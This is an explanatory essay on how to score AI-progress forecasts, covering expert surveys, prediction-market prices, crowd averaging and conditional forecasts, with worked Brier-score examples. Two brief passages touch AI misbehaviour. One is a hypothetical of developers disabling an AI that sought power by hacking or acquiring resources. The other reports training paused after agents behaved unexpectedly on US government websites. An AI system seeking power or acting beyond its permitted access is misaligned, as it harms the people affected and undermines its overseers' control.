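Comparing a survey's combined curve with one person's quote also favors the survey, because an averaged forecast can never have a worse Brier score than its members have on average. At 5.5 years, if the milestone has not arrived, the three imaginary respondents' Brier scores average 0.13, but their averaged forecast scores 0.09. If it has arrived, the figures are 0.53 and 0.49.

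### Levermore's scoring of the 32 tasks

Levermore scored the 2016 survey in February 2023, about 6.5 years after researchers answered it. "Feasible" meant that a lab could do the task within a year, so he allowed a year for a feasible task to become a public result and scored the forecasts at 5.5 years. He counted anything labs had shown publicly by February 2023. He used only the fixed-probability answers, since none of the fixed-year deadlines had passed.

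He judged that AI had met 10 of the 32 tasks, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. He estimated by eye that the experts had expected about 9. To calculate the Brier score, he rounded the experts' probability for each task down to the nearest stated percentile, or up to 10% for the four tasks whose 10% date was still to come. The experts scored 0.19, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% on every task.

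He then rescored the experts with all their forecast waiting times lengthened or shortened. Multiplying the times by 1.2 gave a score of 0.25, and multiplying them by 1.5 gave 0.27. Dividing them by the same factors gave 0.21 and 0.26. He concluded that the experts had been fairly accurate and that their forecasts deserved slightly more weight on tasks still undecided.

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum disputed several outcomes in the comments on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*. One pointed out that DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten 99.8% of human StarCraft players but not the very best, and argued that AI systems could already explain their moves in games. Levermore accepted both points, which cancelled out and left the count at 10. The revised version gives a score of 0.21 (Levermore, 2023).

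The whole change came from the task of explaining game moves. The StarCraft outcome had no effect because the experts' rounded forecast was 50%, which scores 0.25 whether or not the task is met. Their forecast for explaining game moves was 10%, so changing that outcome from unmet to met raised its score from 0.01 to 0.81, and the average over 32 tasks by 0.025. Another reader thought AI could already write a high-school history essay that would earn high marks. Levermore replied that counting this task as met would raise the score to 0.24.

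### The same tasks under other conversion rules

Levermore warned that rounding down "unfairly penalises" the experts. He estimated that this and a related shortcut raised their Brier score by 5% to 10%. Readers can check this using his table, which lists the three median dates and the outcome for every task.

With the revised outcomes, the experts' average score is 0.2125 with rounding down, 0.216 with straight lines joining 0% on the survey date to the three stated points, and 0.218 with lognormal curves through the stated points. Rounding down therefore helped the experts slightly. It worsened their scores on tasks that AI had met, such as the Python task, where they score 0.81 with rounding down and 0.57 with straight lines, but it improved their scores on tasks that AI had not met. For example, they had given AI a 50% chance of beating the best humans at the game Angry Birds within 4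 years and a 90% chance within 6. At 5.5 years, rounding down gives a forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25, while straight lines give 80%, which scores 0.64.

The conversion rule matters much more for the stretched and shortened forecasts. In the last column, the line stays at 90% after the last stated date.

| Waiting times | First version, rounded | Revised outcomes, rounded | Revised outcomes, straight lines |
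|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times longer | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.231 |
| 1.2 times longer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.218 |
| As the experts gave them | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.216 |
| 1.2 times shorter | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.222 |
| 1.5 times shorter | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.246 |

With straight lines, the experts' own dates still score best, but shifting them by 20% in either direction barely worsens the score. Rounding had exaggerated the difference because respondents often gave round numbers. Four tasks had a 50% date of exactly five years. Stretching the forecasts by 1.2 moves that date to six years, just past the cutoff, and the rounded probability drops from 50% to 10%. With straight lines, it falls only from 54% to between 42% and 44%.

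To test whether the experts knew which tasks would come first, Levermore also shuffled their forecasts among the tasks. His one shuffle scored 0.31, but the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, so the experts' ordering contained some information. Giving every task the same 28% chance, in line with the 9 successes Levermore thought the experts expected, would have scored 0.216. The experts did no better, because their confident misses cancelled out what they gained from the ordering.

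### Other checks, and the ten-year answers

*Forecasting AI Progress* tested the 2016 survey with fitted gamma curves. Its median-parameter curves implied that 3.92 milestones would be met by 1 January 2022, with a 95% interval of 1 to 7. The paper counts two that were met. Pluribus beat top poker players in 2019, and Agent57 beat the human benchmark on Atari games in 2020. The difference between the implied and actual counts was not statistically significant.

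That seems hard to reconcile with Levermore's 9 expected and 10 met. The curves include the fixed-year answers, which tend to be later, and the paper's count stops more than a year before his. The two analyses also disagree about an outcome, because Levermore marks both of the survey's Atari tasks as unmet. The paper's test is also weaker than a Brier score, because a forecaster who correctly expects four successes passes it even if they were wrong about which tasks would succeed.

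In his 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the median dates with the years when AI achieved each task. For the 2016 survey, he counted six tasks that came earlier than expected and six that came later. He then graded a repeat survey from 2022 and found nine early and none late. The second count is weaker evidence against the respondents than it seems, because every median date in the 2022 survey was 2024 or later. In 2023, a task could therefore be early but not yet late (an example of censoring). His stronger evidence against the 2022 respondents is that they predicted AI would win at poker in 2027, eight years after Pluribus had done so.

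Alexander suggests that people habitually give the same number of years for anything "hard but possible", whenever they are asked. In the six years between the two surveys, the median task's expected date moved back by three years. If he is right, the 2016 group scored well partly through lucky timing of the survey.

The ten-year answers from 2016 came due in May and June 2026. Nobody appears to have published scores for them yet. Following Levermore in allowing another year for a task's feasibility to become public would delay scoring until mid-2027.

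The fixed-probability answers will be of limited use for scoring at ten years. For 15 of the 32 tasks, the median respondent named ten years as the 50% date, so each of those tasks will score 0.25 whether or not AI can do it by then. Respondents given the fixed-year form were asked directly about ten years and gave other probabilities, so their answers provide a better test.

The 2019 survey should be easier to score because respondents predicted when each milestone would be achieved and made public, rather than when it would be feasible. Scorers therefore don't have to guess what a lab could have done if it had tried.

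### The form of the question changes the answer

People tend to forecast later arrival when a question fixes the year and asks for the probability. In 2016, the median respondent said it would take 10 years to reach a 50% chance that AI could write a top-forty song, but the median answer was only 27.5% when the question asked for the probability within 10 years. For high-level machine intelligence, the median answers were 40 years for a 50% chance and 30% for the probability within 40 years. If the yearly hazard is constant, a 30% chance within 40 years implies a median arrival time of 78 years.

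Grace and colleagues report that question form affected the answers to all their prediction questions. Their regression on high-level machine intelligence implies that the fixed-probability form shortened the median time to arrival by about 29%, after allowing for factors such as region and seniority. The effect was larger in the 2019 survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* gives it as 57%, but its regression coefficient is −0.57 on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to 43%.

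Levermore compared ten narrow tasks for which both forms gave an answer at ten years. The fixed-year form gave a later forecast for five, the same forecast for three and an earlier one for two. He concluded that the effect is common but not universal. Ten tasks are too few to say much more, but they rule out correcting every fixed-year answer by one standard amount.

The analyst's choice of form affects the score. At ten years, the fixed-probability forecast for the top-forty song scores 0.25 whether or not AI had met the task. The fixed-year forecast scores 0.08 if AI had not met it and 0.53 if it had. An analyst who chooses the form after seeing the outcomes can make the same survey population appear more or less accurate.

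The two forms happen to give similar probabilities for the song at 5.5 years. A reader of Levermore's post suggested converting the fixed-year answers by assuming a constant yearly hazard, which turns 27.5% within ten years into 16% within 5.5. The straight line through the fixed-probability answers gives 14%. But the fixed-year answers include no probability for any date before year ten, so the 16% depends heavily on the assumption of a constant hazard.

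Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which question form is more accurate, so they averaged the two. Averaging is a fair way to describe what the surveyed researchers believed, but for scoring it is more informative to score each form separately at the dates in its questions, because the deadlines that have passed will then show which form did better. Two groups being compared should have answered the same form, since a difference in question form could otherwise look like a difference in foresight.

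Changing the event being forecast can have even larger effects. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines could do every task, and others when machines could do every occupation. The combined 50% date was 45 years away for tasks and 122 years away for occupations, although the two questions sound almost equivalent.

### When a percentage is not a probability

Some survey answers look like probabilities but measure something else. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios for AI in 2030: slow, moderate and rapid progress. It asked its expert panelists what percentage of them would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched the general level of progress. The average answer for "rapid" was 23% of panelists, but the institute's report and its announcement post, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

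*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) objected that a forecast share of panelists is not a probability. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, credits Yarrow Bouchard with catching the mistake and works through the arithmetic. Imagine an expert who thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 49 of 57 panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 11 to choose it if it does not. Her expected number is

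0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 11 = 20,

or 35% of the panel. The institute planned to score the answers by squared error, which rewards reporting the mean, so 35% is her best answer. Under absolute error, which rewards the median, it would be 11 panelists, or about 20%. Neither number is her probability of rapid progress.

To recover the probability P from a forecast share, an analyst would need to know what share the expert expects in each case:

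P = (forecast share − share if not rapid) / (share if rapid − share if not rapid).

The survey did not ask for those two shares, and the result depends heavily on them. This is what a forecast share of 23% could mean:

| Expected share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Expected share if it is not | Implied probability of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
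| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |

An expert would give the same number to both questions only if they expected the panel to be unanimous and right. Respondents may not have noticed the difference either. The question was three and a half pages long, and titotal reports that one panelist, a superforecaster, admitted misreading it. Some answers may therefore be probabilities and others shares, and there is no way to tell which are which.

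The institute defended the design by arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true. A direct question about progress would then have no objective outcome to score, but anyone can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, added that the question separates a panelist's own view from the group's. A panelist who will always vote "rapid" can still accurately forecast how the others will vote. titotal accepted that some questions should be scorable, but replied that a single number cannot separate the two views. An answer of 50% could come from someone who trusts the panel and thinks rapid progress is as likely as not, or from someone who thinks the panel will vote at random.

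Karger also argued that the mistake had little effect on the report, whose five main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence. titotal agreed that the mistake did not undermine the report as a whole. The institute corrected the report and the post. The report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the state of AI most closely matches the rapid scenario.

The corrected number can be scored without any conversion. If 30% of the panel choose "rapid" in 2030, the squared error is (0.23 − 0.30)² = 0.0049. This score is not comparable with another group's Brier score for the probability of rapid progress, which measures error in predicting an event rather than a vote. titotal suggests asking both how likely each scenario is and how the panel will vote.

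## Reading market prices and crowd forecasts as probabilities

When a contract that pays one dollar if a milestone happens by a deadline trades at 30 cents, the usual rule is to read the price as a 30% probability. But traders only buy and sell, whereas survey respondents state a probability. The price that balances the trades depends on how much each trader bets as well as on what each believes.

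### From beliefs to a price

Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, showed that a market price can be far from the traders' mean belief. He assumed that all traders stake their whole budget on whichever side looks cheap to them, however small the advantage, and that rich and poor traders hold similar beliefs. Every Yes contract needs a matching No contract, so at a price of 30 cents, the Yes side puts up 30% of the money. Under Manski's assumptions, 30% of traders must then believe that the chance is above 30%, but their beliefs can be anywhere above that level and the other traders' beliefs anywhere below it. If the price is p, the mean belief can lie anywhere between p² and 2p − p², or between 9% and 51% in this example.

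Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied with more cautious traders, who bet more as the price moves away from their belief but avoid risking everything. Under one standard model of such caution, logarithmic utility, a trader with wealth y and belief q buys

y(q − p) / (p(1 − p))

contracts, and a negative number means betting against the milestone. Purchases and sales balance when p equals the average belief, weighted by wealth. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also tried other attitudes to risk. When beliefs covered a range of ten percentage points, the price was typically within a point of the mean belief, and the gap was smallest between 20 and 80 cents. It grew as beliefs spread out, so their result is less reassuring for contracts on human-level AI, where experts often disagree by decades.

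### Interest on a distant contract

Suppose a contract will pay one dollar in five years if an AI system has written a bestseller by then. A trader thinks the chance is 60%, so on average she expects to collect 60 cents. She could instead buy bonds that pay 4% a year. The most she will pay for the contract is the sum that would grow to 60 cents in bonds:

q / (1 + r)^T = 0.60 / 1.04⁵ = 49.3 cents

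where r is the yearly interest rate and T is the number of years. At 55 cents the contract looks cheap to her, but she still won't buy it.

She won't bet against the milestone when Yes costs 55 cents either. A No contract has a 40% chance of paying her, so it is worth 0.40 / 1.04⁵ = 32.9 cents to her today. She can buy one for that price or less only when Yes costs at least 67.1 cents.

| Yearly interest rate | She buys Yes below | She buys No when Yes is above |
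|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.0 cents | 60.0 cents |
| 2% | 54.3 cents | 63.8 cents |
| 4% | 49.3 cents | 67.1 cents |
| 8% | 40.8 cents | 72.8 cents |

These figures assume that both sides wait the full five years. If the exchange pays Yes holders as soon as the milestone is reached, she can pay slightly more.

Page and Clemen derived this no-trade zone in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (2013) and showed that it tends to push prices towards 50 cents. At 4% interest, someone who believes a milestone has a 10% chance of being reached within five years will not bet against it until the price passes 26 cents, so enthusiasts can hold the price at 20 cents with few people betting against them. In 1,787 markets on Intrade, an early prediction exchange, events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time.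 The bias was stronger when more than 100 days remained.

Exchanges have since started to pay interest. Kalshi began in October 2024, and Polymarket followed in September 2025 with 4% on selected long-dated contracts. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) simulates markets with language models as traders, because too few long-dated contracts have resolved to measure the effect. Moving the deadline from four days to two years biased the simulated prices by only 0.72 percentage points, compared with the 4.7 to 10.9 points that Page and Clemen found. Paying interest removed about 83% of the loss in accuracy. But language models may trade more rationally than people, so this is weak evidence about how large the bias is on a real exchange.

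The interest effect is easiest to see when nobody doubts the outcome. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, describe a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months, No traded at around 96 cents. Anyone who bought it and held it until it resolved would earn about 4.2%, so the price was consistent with traders being certain of No, and the 4 cents on Yes did not have to mean a 4% chance. They estimated from many near-certain contracts that traders demanded an average return of 3% to 7% a year, depending on the method.

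Gebele and Matthes correct a price by dividing it by the discount for waiting. Correcting both sides of a contract this way can make the probabilities add up to more than 100%. For example, dividing 96 cents and 4 cents by 0.96 gives 100% and 4.2%. It is better to correct only the favoured side and assign the rest of the 100% to the other. The correction has little effect on the Brier score. In their sample, it lowered the score for contracts more than 180 days from settlement from 0.1070 to 0.1063.

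### Fees, thin trading and longshots

Kalshi charges each side a fee of 0.07p(1 − p) dollars per contract, which is about 1.5 cents at a price of 30 cents. At that price, a buyer profits on average only if the probability is above 31.5%, and a seller only if it is below 28.5%.

The gap between buyers' and sellers' offers can matter more. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2025), in *Makers and Takers*, give the example of a Kalshi contract on US inflation for which the best offer to sell was 32 cents, while the best offer to buy and the last trade were both 28 cents. The midpoint, 30 cents, is usually a better reading than the last trade, which may also be old. If few people trade a contract, even the midpoint may reflect one person's opinion. Bürgi and colleagues left out contracts with less than $1,000 of trading or a final gap of more than 20 cents. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*,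 a check of the play-money site Manifold, left out markets that had fewer than three traders or lasted less than a week, which removed about a third of them. Such filters make prices more meaningful, but they also change which questions are covered.

Contracts on unlikely events tend to cost too much and contracts on likely events too little, a pattern called the favourite-longshot bias. It appears on Kalshi even within ten days of closing, when interest hardly affects prices. People who bought contracts there for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. If a 5-cent contract loses its buyers 60% on average, the event happens only 2% of the time. In a later version of the paper, Bürgi and colleagues found that modest disagreement among traders and a small tendency to overstate small probabilities were enough to reproduce the pattern.

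The size of the bias depends on how analysts count related contracts. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, studied 588 million Polymarket trades. Purchases below 10 cents lost 6.3% when every contract counted equally, but gained 4.1% when the researchers grouped contracts by event and counted every event equally. Pooling all the money spent gave a loss of 19.3%, but the margin of error included zero. Results for the Tech category also depended on the weighting.

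An analyst who wants to undo the bias can stretch prices away from 50%. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, does this with log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). He fits

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price

where b = 1 means no compression towards 50% and a larger b means more. More than a month before Kalshi contracts resolved, b averaged 1.32, which (with a set to zero) turns 70 cents into 75%. But b was 1.73 for politics and 0.96 for entertainment, which would turn the same 70 cents into 81% or 69%. Le has no separate category for AI, so we don't know which of these corrections an AI milestone needs.

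Manifold uses play money, so its users cannot put their stakes into bonds, but a long bet still keeps them from using that money in quicker markets. Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest that when people trade mostly for fun, the price may settle at the probability they roughly agree on. This is plausible for a popular question, but less so for an obscure one with four traders.

For scoring, I would use the raw price as the main probability, because it is the number the public saw, and use corrected prices to check whether a ranking stays the same.

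 A correction fitted to later outcomes would also give the market the benefit of hindsight, which survey respondents never get.

### Contracts on successive deadlines

One contract gives one deadline probability. Contracts on the same milestone with successive deadlines form a ladder that traces out the arrival distribution. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* collects forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold, and in June 2026 it listed probabilities that AGI would arrive before various years. The last column applies Le's average stretch of 1.32 to them. This is only an illustration, because he estimated the stretch from real-money contracts on other subjects.

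| AGI before | Listed probability | Added since the row above | After stretching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 27% | | 21% |
| 2030 | 49% | 22 points | 49% |
| 2031 | 57% | 8 points | 59% |
| 2035 | 68% | 11 points | 73% |
| 2046 | 84% | 16 points | 90% |

The remaining 16% is for 2046 or later, or never. "Before 2030" means by the end of 2029, so the median falls early in 2030. Linear interpolation gives probabilities for deadlines between two rungs, such as 38% for the end of 2028.

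Stretching hardly moves the median, but it lowers the early probabilities and raises the late ones. So if prices do lean towards 50%, an uncorrected ladder makes the crowd look less sure of the date than it is.

Small differences between rungs are often noise. The full list gives 74% before 2036 and 75% before 2037, and taken literally it makes arrival in 2035 six times as likely as arrival in 2036. An analyst should smooth such jumps, and average any rungs where the probability falls as the date gets later. The rungs must also use the same definition of the outcome. AI Digest lists another AGI question, about human-level cognitive tasks, at 23% by December 2028. That is lower than the 27% for AGI before 2028 even though the deadline is later, so the two questions shouldn't be combined in one ladder.

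A single arrival date settles every rung. Counting a ladder of fourteen contracts as fourteen independent successes or failures would greatly overstate the evidence.

### A date distribution with an open end

On Metaculus, forecasters can draw a whole distribution over dates. Many questions have an open upper bound, so forecasters can also give a probability to dates beyond the range shown. Suppose a question about the AI bestseller covers 2027 to 2036, and the crowd puts 45% on dates up to the end of 2029, 35% on the rest of the range and 20% beyond it. The deadline probability for the end of 2029 is then 45%.

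Rescaling the visible part of the curve to 100% would wrongly give 45 / 80 = 56%. If no bestseller appears by then, this mistake raises the Brier score from 0.20 to 0.32. For a deadline after 2036, the forecast gives only limits, such as 80% to 100% for 2040. If the crowd puts more than half its probability beyond the range, the curve doesn't show a median date.

### The Metaculus record on AI questions

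In 2023, Metaculus published an analysis of its resolved AI questions, 64 with yes-or-no answers and 88 with numerical or date answers. It scored two combined forecasts. The community prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The Metaculus prediction gives more weight to people with good records and pushes the result away from 50%.

| Forecast | Brier score, 64 binary questions | CRPS, 88 continuous questions |
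|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline | 0.250 | 0.172 |

The binary baseline is a forecast of 50% on every question, and the continuous baseline spreads probability evenly over the range. Weighting by past performance helped on the binary questions but not on the continuous ones. A Metaculus researcher explained in the comments that the community had been overconfident on its worst continuous questions, and that pushing the forecasts further from the middle made the overconfidence worse.

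The community's binary forecasts had a Brier score of 0.207 on all 64 questions and 0.237 on a small subset. Critics cited the subset's score when they called the forecasts "near chance". The choice of questions changed the score by 0.030, more than the 0.025 gained by weighting the forecasters. Neither score measures skill alone, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 30% or 70% on every question would still score 0.21 on average.

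Sixty-four questions is also a small sample. Metaculus simulated a perfectly calibrated crowd and found that it would score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. By a rough calculation, if the crowd had said 29% or 71% on every question and the questions were independent, luck would typically shift its average score by about 0.024. Its lead of 0.043 over a constant 50% forecast is a little under twice that, so the crowd was probably better, but the binary questions alone aren't enough to be sure.

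The results for continuous questions are stronger: their score is 44% below the baseline, compared with 17% for the binary questions. But Metaculus rescales every range to run from 0 to 1, so its CRPS is not in years. A CRPS of 0.49 years becomes 0.049 on a ten-year range and about 0.01 on a fifty-year range. The baseline, an even spread over the range, is also easy to beat when the range is needlessly wide. Many of the questions were not about milestones, because the AI category includes funding, laws and company strategy.

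Newer scores for AI questions alone are hard to find. The closest are the Polymarket returns for Tech contracts that had resolved by 29 March 2026, but these measure what buyers earned rather than how accurate the prices were. Metaculus's figures average each forecast over the life of its question, so a price or forecast read on a single date could score quite differently.

### Crowds and individuals

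A market price and a community median both combine many people's views, so some individual errors cancel out, as they do in an averaged survey forecast. For the average forecast and the Brier score, the gain has an exact size:

average of the members' scores = score of the average forecast + variance of the forecasts

Suppose five people give a milestone probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 90%. Their average is 40% and the variance is 0.08. If the milestone doesn't happen, the five score 0.24 on average and the combined forecast scores 0.16. If it does happen, the figures are 0.44 and 0.36. Averaging the forecasts improves the score by 0.08 in both cases, even though no one in the group knows more than before.

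Suppose a researcher said 45% in an interview and the milestone didn't happen. Her score is 0.20, which is worse than the group's 0.16 but better than its average member's. A headline saying "the crowd beat the expert" would be true, but we couldn't tell from it whether the people in the crowd understood AI better than she did.

Taking the median usually helps too, but it isn't guaranteed to. The median of the five forecasts is 30%, which scores 0.49 if the milestone happens, worse than their average score of 0.44.

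An analyst can compare individuals fairly by scoring each member of the crowd separately and reporting what share of them the researcher beat on the same questions. When comparing crowds, the analyst should combine both groups' forecasts by the same method and allow for differences in group size. If the five people above represent a large population, a random group of n people has an expected score of 0.16 + 0.08/n when the milestone doesn't happen, which is 0.24 for one person, 0.176 for five and 0.161 for a hundred. Most of the gain comes from the first few members, so a difference in size matters much more when one panel has five people than when both have at least fifty. The analyst can remove the effect of size by repeatedly drawing groups of the smaller size from the larger panel.

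A market price is a crowd forecast, so the natural comparison is with a combined survey. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, made that comparison using the same people for both, so neither method could do better by having more or better-informed participants. Participants traded on geopolitical events, and before each trade they reported how likely they thought the event was. The researchers compared the market's prices with the combined reports and concluded that "just asking" people was surprisingly informative.

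## Scoring conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives a probability that applies only if some other event happens, and that event may not happen. Ruth wrote, "If the cost of running AI models halves by the end of 2027, I give 60% to an AI bestseller by the end of 2028." If costs don't halve, it isn't clear that an analyst can score her forecast.

Sarma and colleagues want more forecasts of this kind. They point out that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance still knows little about whether a particular action would change that chance. A decision-maker may not be able to learn this from Ruth's sentence either.

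### Three statements that sound alike

Suppose we represent Ruth's beliefs as 100 equally likely futures. She thinks costs usually halve when there is an investment boom, and that a boom also funds better writing models.

| | Investment boom | No boom |
|---|---|---|
| Costs halve | 36 futures, 24 with an AI bestseller | 4 futures, none with one |
| Costs don't halve | 9 futures, 6 with one | 51 futures, none with one |

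Costs halve in 40 futures, and 24 of those have an AI bestseller. Her conditional probability is therefore

P(bestseller given halving) = P(both) / P(halving) = 0.24 / 0.40 = 60%.

Over all 100 futures there are 30 bestsellers, which is the 30% she gives to the end of 2028 without any condition.

Now suppose a government subsidises computing so that costs halve in every future, and nothing else changes. Booms become no more common, so a bestseller still appears in only 30 futures. Ruth's 60% is correct as a conditional probability, but it would be wrong as the probability of a bestseller if the government halved costs. She thinks cheap computing is a sign of a boom and has no effect on bestsellers. The two probabilities would be equal if chance alone decided whether costs halved, but governments don't choose AI policies at random.

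The third kind of statement is a forecast with a vague or unstated escape clause. One example is "if progress continues, we'll have an AI bestseller by 2028". The speaker hasn't said what would count as progress continuing, and so can blame any miss on the clause. Other forecasts leave the clause out altogether. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. (An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.) In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that they had not been clear about whether their forecasts allowed for a deliberate slowdown. Their supplementary materials implied that the forecasts did, but some of the forecasters had assumed the opposite.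 So the mid-2028 median could have been either an unconditional forecast or one that assumed no deliberate slowdown.

### Void, multiply or ignore

An analyst can treat Ruth's 60% in three ways. One is to void it if costs don't halve. Another is to multiply it by her 40% for the condition and score the resulting 24% against the event that both things happen. The last is to ignore the condition and score 60% as her probability of a bestseller. These are the Brier scores:

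| What happens | Void | Multiply | Ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs halve, bestseller | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Costs halve, no bestseller | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Costs don't halve, bestseller | No score | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Costs don't halve, no bestseller | No score | 0.06 | 0.36 |

Voiding works like a called-off bet, in which both sides get their money back if the condition fails. Say a contract costs x dollars, pays one dollar if there is a bestseller, and refunds the price if costs don't halve. Ruth's expected profit is

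0.24(1 − x) − 0.16x = 0.24 − 0.40x

which is zero at 60 cents, her conditional probability. The Brier score also gives her a reason to report 60%. If voided forecasts count as zero, the chance of voiding shrinks her expected score by the same factor whatever she reports, so the score stays proper. Voiding is therefore fair to someone who stated a conditional probability, provided the forecaster named the condition in advance and people can agree on whether it held. It also lets a forecaster avoid ever being wrong by choosing conditions that rarely hold, so analysts should report how many forecasts they voided.

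When the condition and the outcome share a cause, voiding is unfair to someone who made a causal claim. There is a boom in 45% of Ruth's futures but in 90% of those where costs halve, so the analyst scores her almost entirely in boom years. A colleague who agrees with her about all 100 futures, but was asked about the subsidy, would say 30%. If the analyst scores both of them only when costs halve, his expected Brier score is 0.33 and hers is 0.24, so he looks like the worse forecaster even though they agree. Anyone who gave an unconditional 30% is penalized in the same way if the analyst compares them with Ruth only on the cases where costs halve.

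Multiplying is fair when the forecaster gave both probabilities beforehand. If the analyst has to supply the probability of the condition, the score partly measures the analyst's judgment. The product equals the unconditional probability of the milestone only if the milestone is impossible without the condition. Ruth's 60% and 40% are consistent with a probability of anywhere from 24% to 84% for a bestseller, depending on what she expects if costs don't halve.

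In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) about events that would change their estimate of human extinction from AI by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how their estimate of extinction risk would change if it happened and if it didn't. An analyst can use these three numbers to check that the two conditional estimates, weighted by the event's probability, average to the forecaster's overall estimate.

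These are still conditional probabilities, not causal claims. One of the events was AI developers having to disable a system that had sought power, for example by hacking or acquiring resources. An expert could raise her estimate of the probability of extinction on hearing this news, because it is evidence of danger, even if she believed that the scare itself made people more careful. McCaslin and her co-authors suggest checking, as the questions resolve in 2030, whether forecasters change their views as they said they would. That would test only the consistency of the conditional forecasts, but it could be done long before 2100.

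Ignoring a condition is right when the forecaster never stated it, because the public heard an unconditional forecast and every failed forecast rested on some assumption that turned out to be false. If the condition was explicit, ignoring it is fair only when the forecaster was nearly certain that it would hold. Ruth was not nearly certain, and if her 60% is scored unconditionally, its expected Brier score by her own beliefs is 0.30. That is worse than the 0.21 she would have expected from the 30% she would have given if asked for an unconditional forecast.

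### The 80% and the 2050

In its survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel two linked questions about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists first gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it does. The first answer is an actual probability, unlike the panel shares that caused the earlier dispute.

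In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that agreement comes before 2100 and, if it does, a date of 2050. The heading above these results shortens them to "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which omits the condition, so anyone who reads only the heading will think the experts' overall median is earlier than it is.

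Multiplying suits this case, because agreement by 2050 is impossible without agreement before 2100. There is no second branch to add:

P(by 2050) = 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%.

The experts' other percentiles convert in the same way.

| Agreed AGI by | If it comes before 2100 | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional median is the year in which the middle column reaches 62.5%, since 0.80 × 0.625 = 50%. Linear interpolation between 2050 and 2065 gives 2057 or 2058. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so their unconditional probability by 2047 is about 40%.

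The 40% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.16 if the panel hasn't agreed by 2050 that AGI exists, and 0.36 if it has. An analyst who mistook 2050 for the unconditional median would treat it as a 50% forecast and record 0.25 in either case.

Voiding would work badly here. Agreement in 2045 would show at once that the condition held, but without agreement, nobody could be sure before 2100 that it had failed. An analyst working in 2051 would therefore have scores only for the futures in which AGI came early.

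The 40% is an approximation because it is the product of two panel medians, and the expert who gives the median answer to one question may not give the median answer to the other. For example, two imaginary panels of three experts both have median answers of 80% for agreement before 2100 and 50% for agreement by 2050 if it comes at all.

| | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Panelist A | 60% × 90% = 54% | 60% × 50% = 30% |
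| Panelist B | 80% × 30% = 24% | 80% × 20% = 16% |
| Panelist C | 95% × 50% = 48% | 95% × 90% = 86% |
| Median of the products | 48% | 30% |

The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each panelist's two answers before taking the median. Until someone does that, the published figures allow no estimate more precise than "roughly 40%".

### Did the 2026 training pauses void a forecast?

In their August post, Lifland and his co-authors decided that their forecasts would from then on be "conditional on things going as fast as is technically feasible". They gave government intervention as an example of what this ruled out. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) later reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's August forecast gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving before 2029. The term means AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers.

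The August post appeared on the 16th. Two days later OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned run was still on hold, and that tighter security had significantly delayed its research. OpenAI stopped training its newest models again in September, after agents behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. The Insider's *OpenAI приостановила обучение новых ИИ-моделей после серии инцидентов* calls this the second pause in three months. Training resumed on 1 October, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*.

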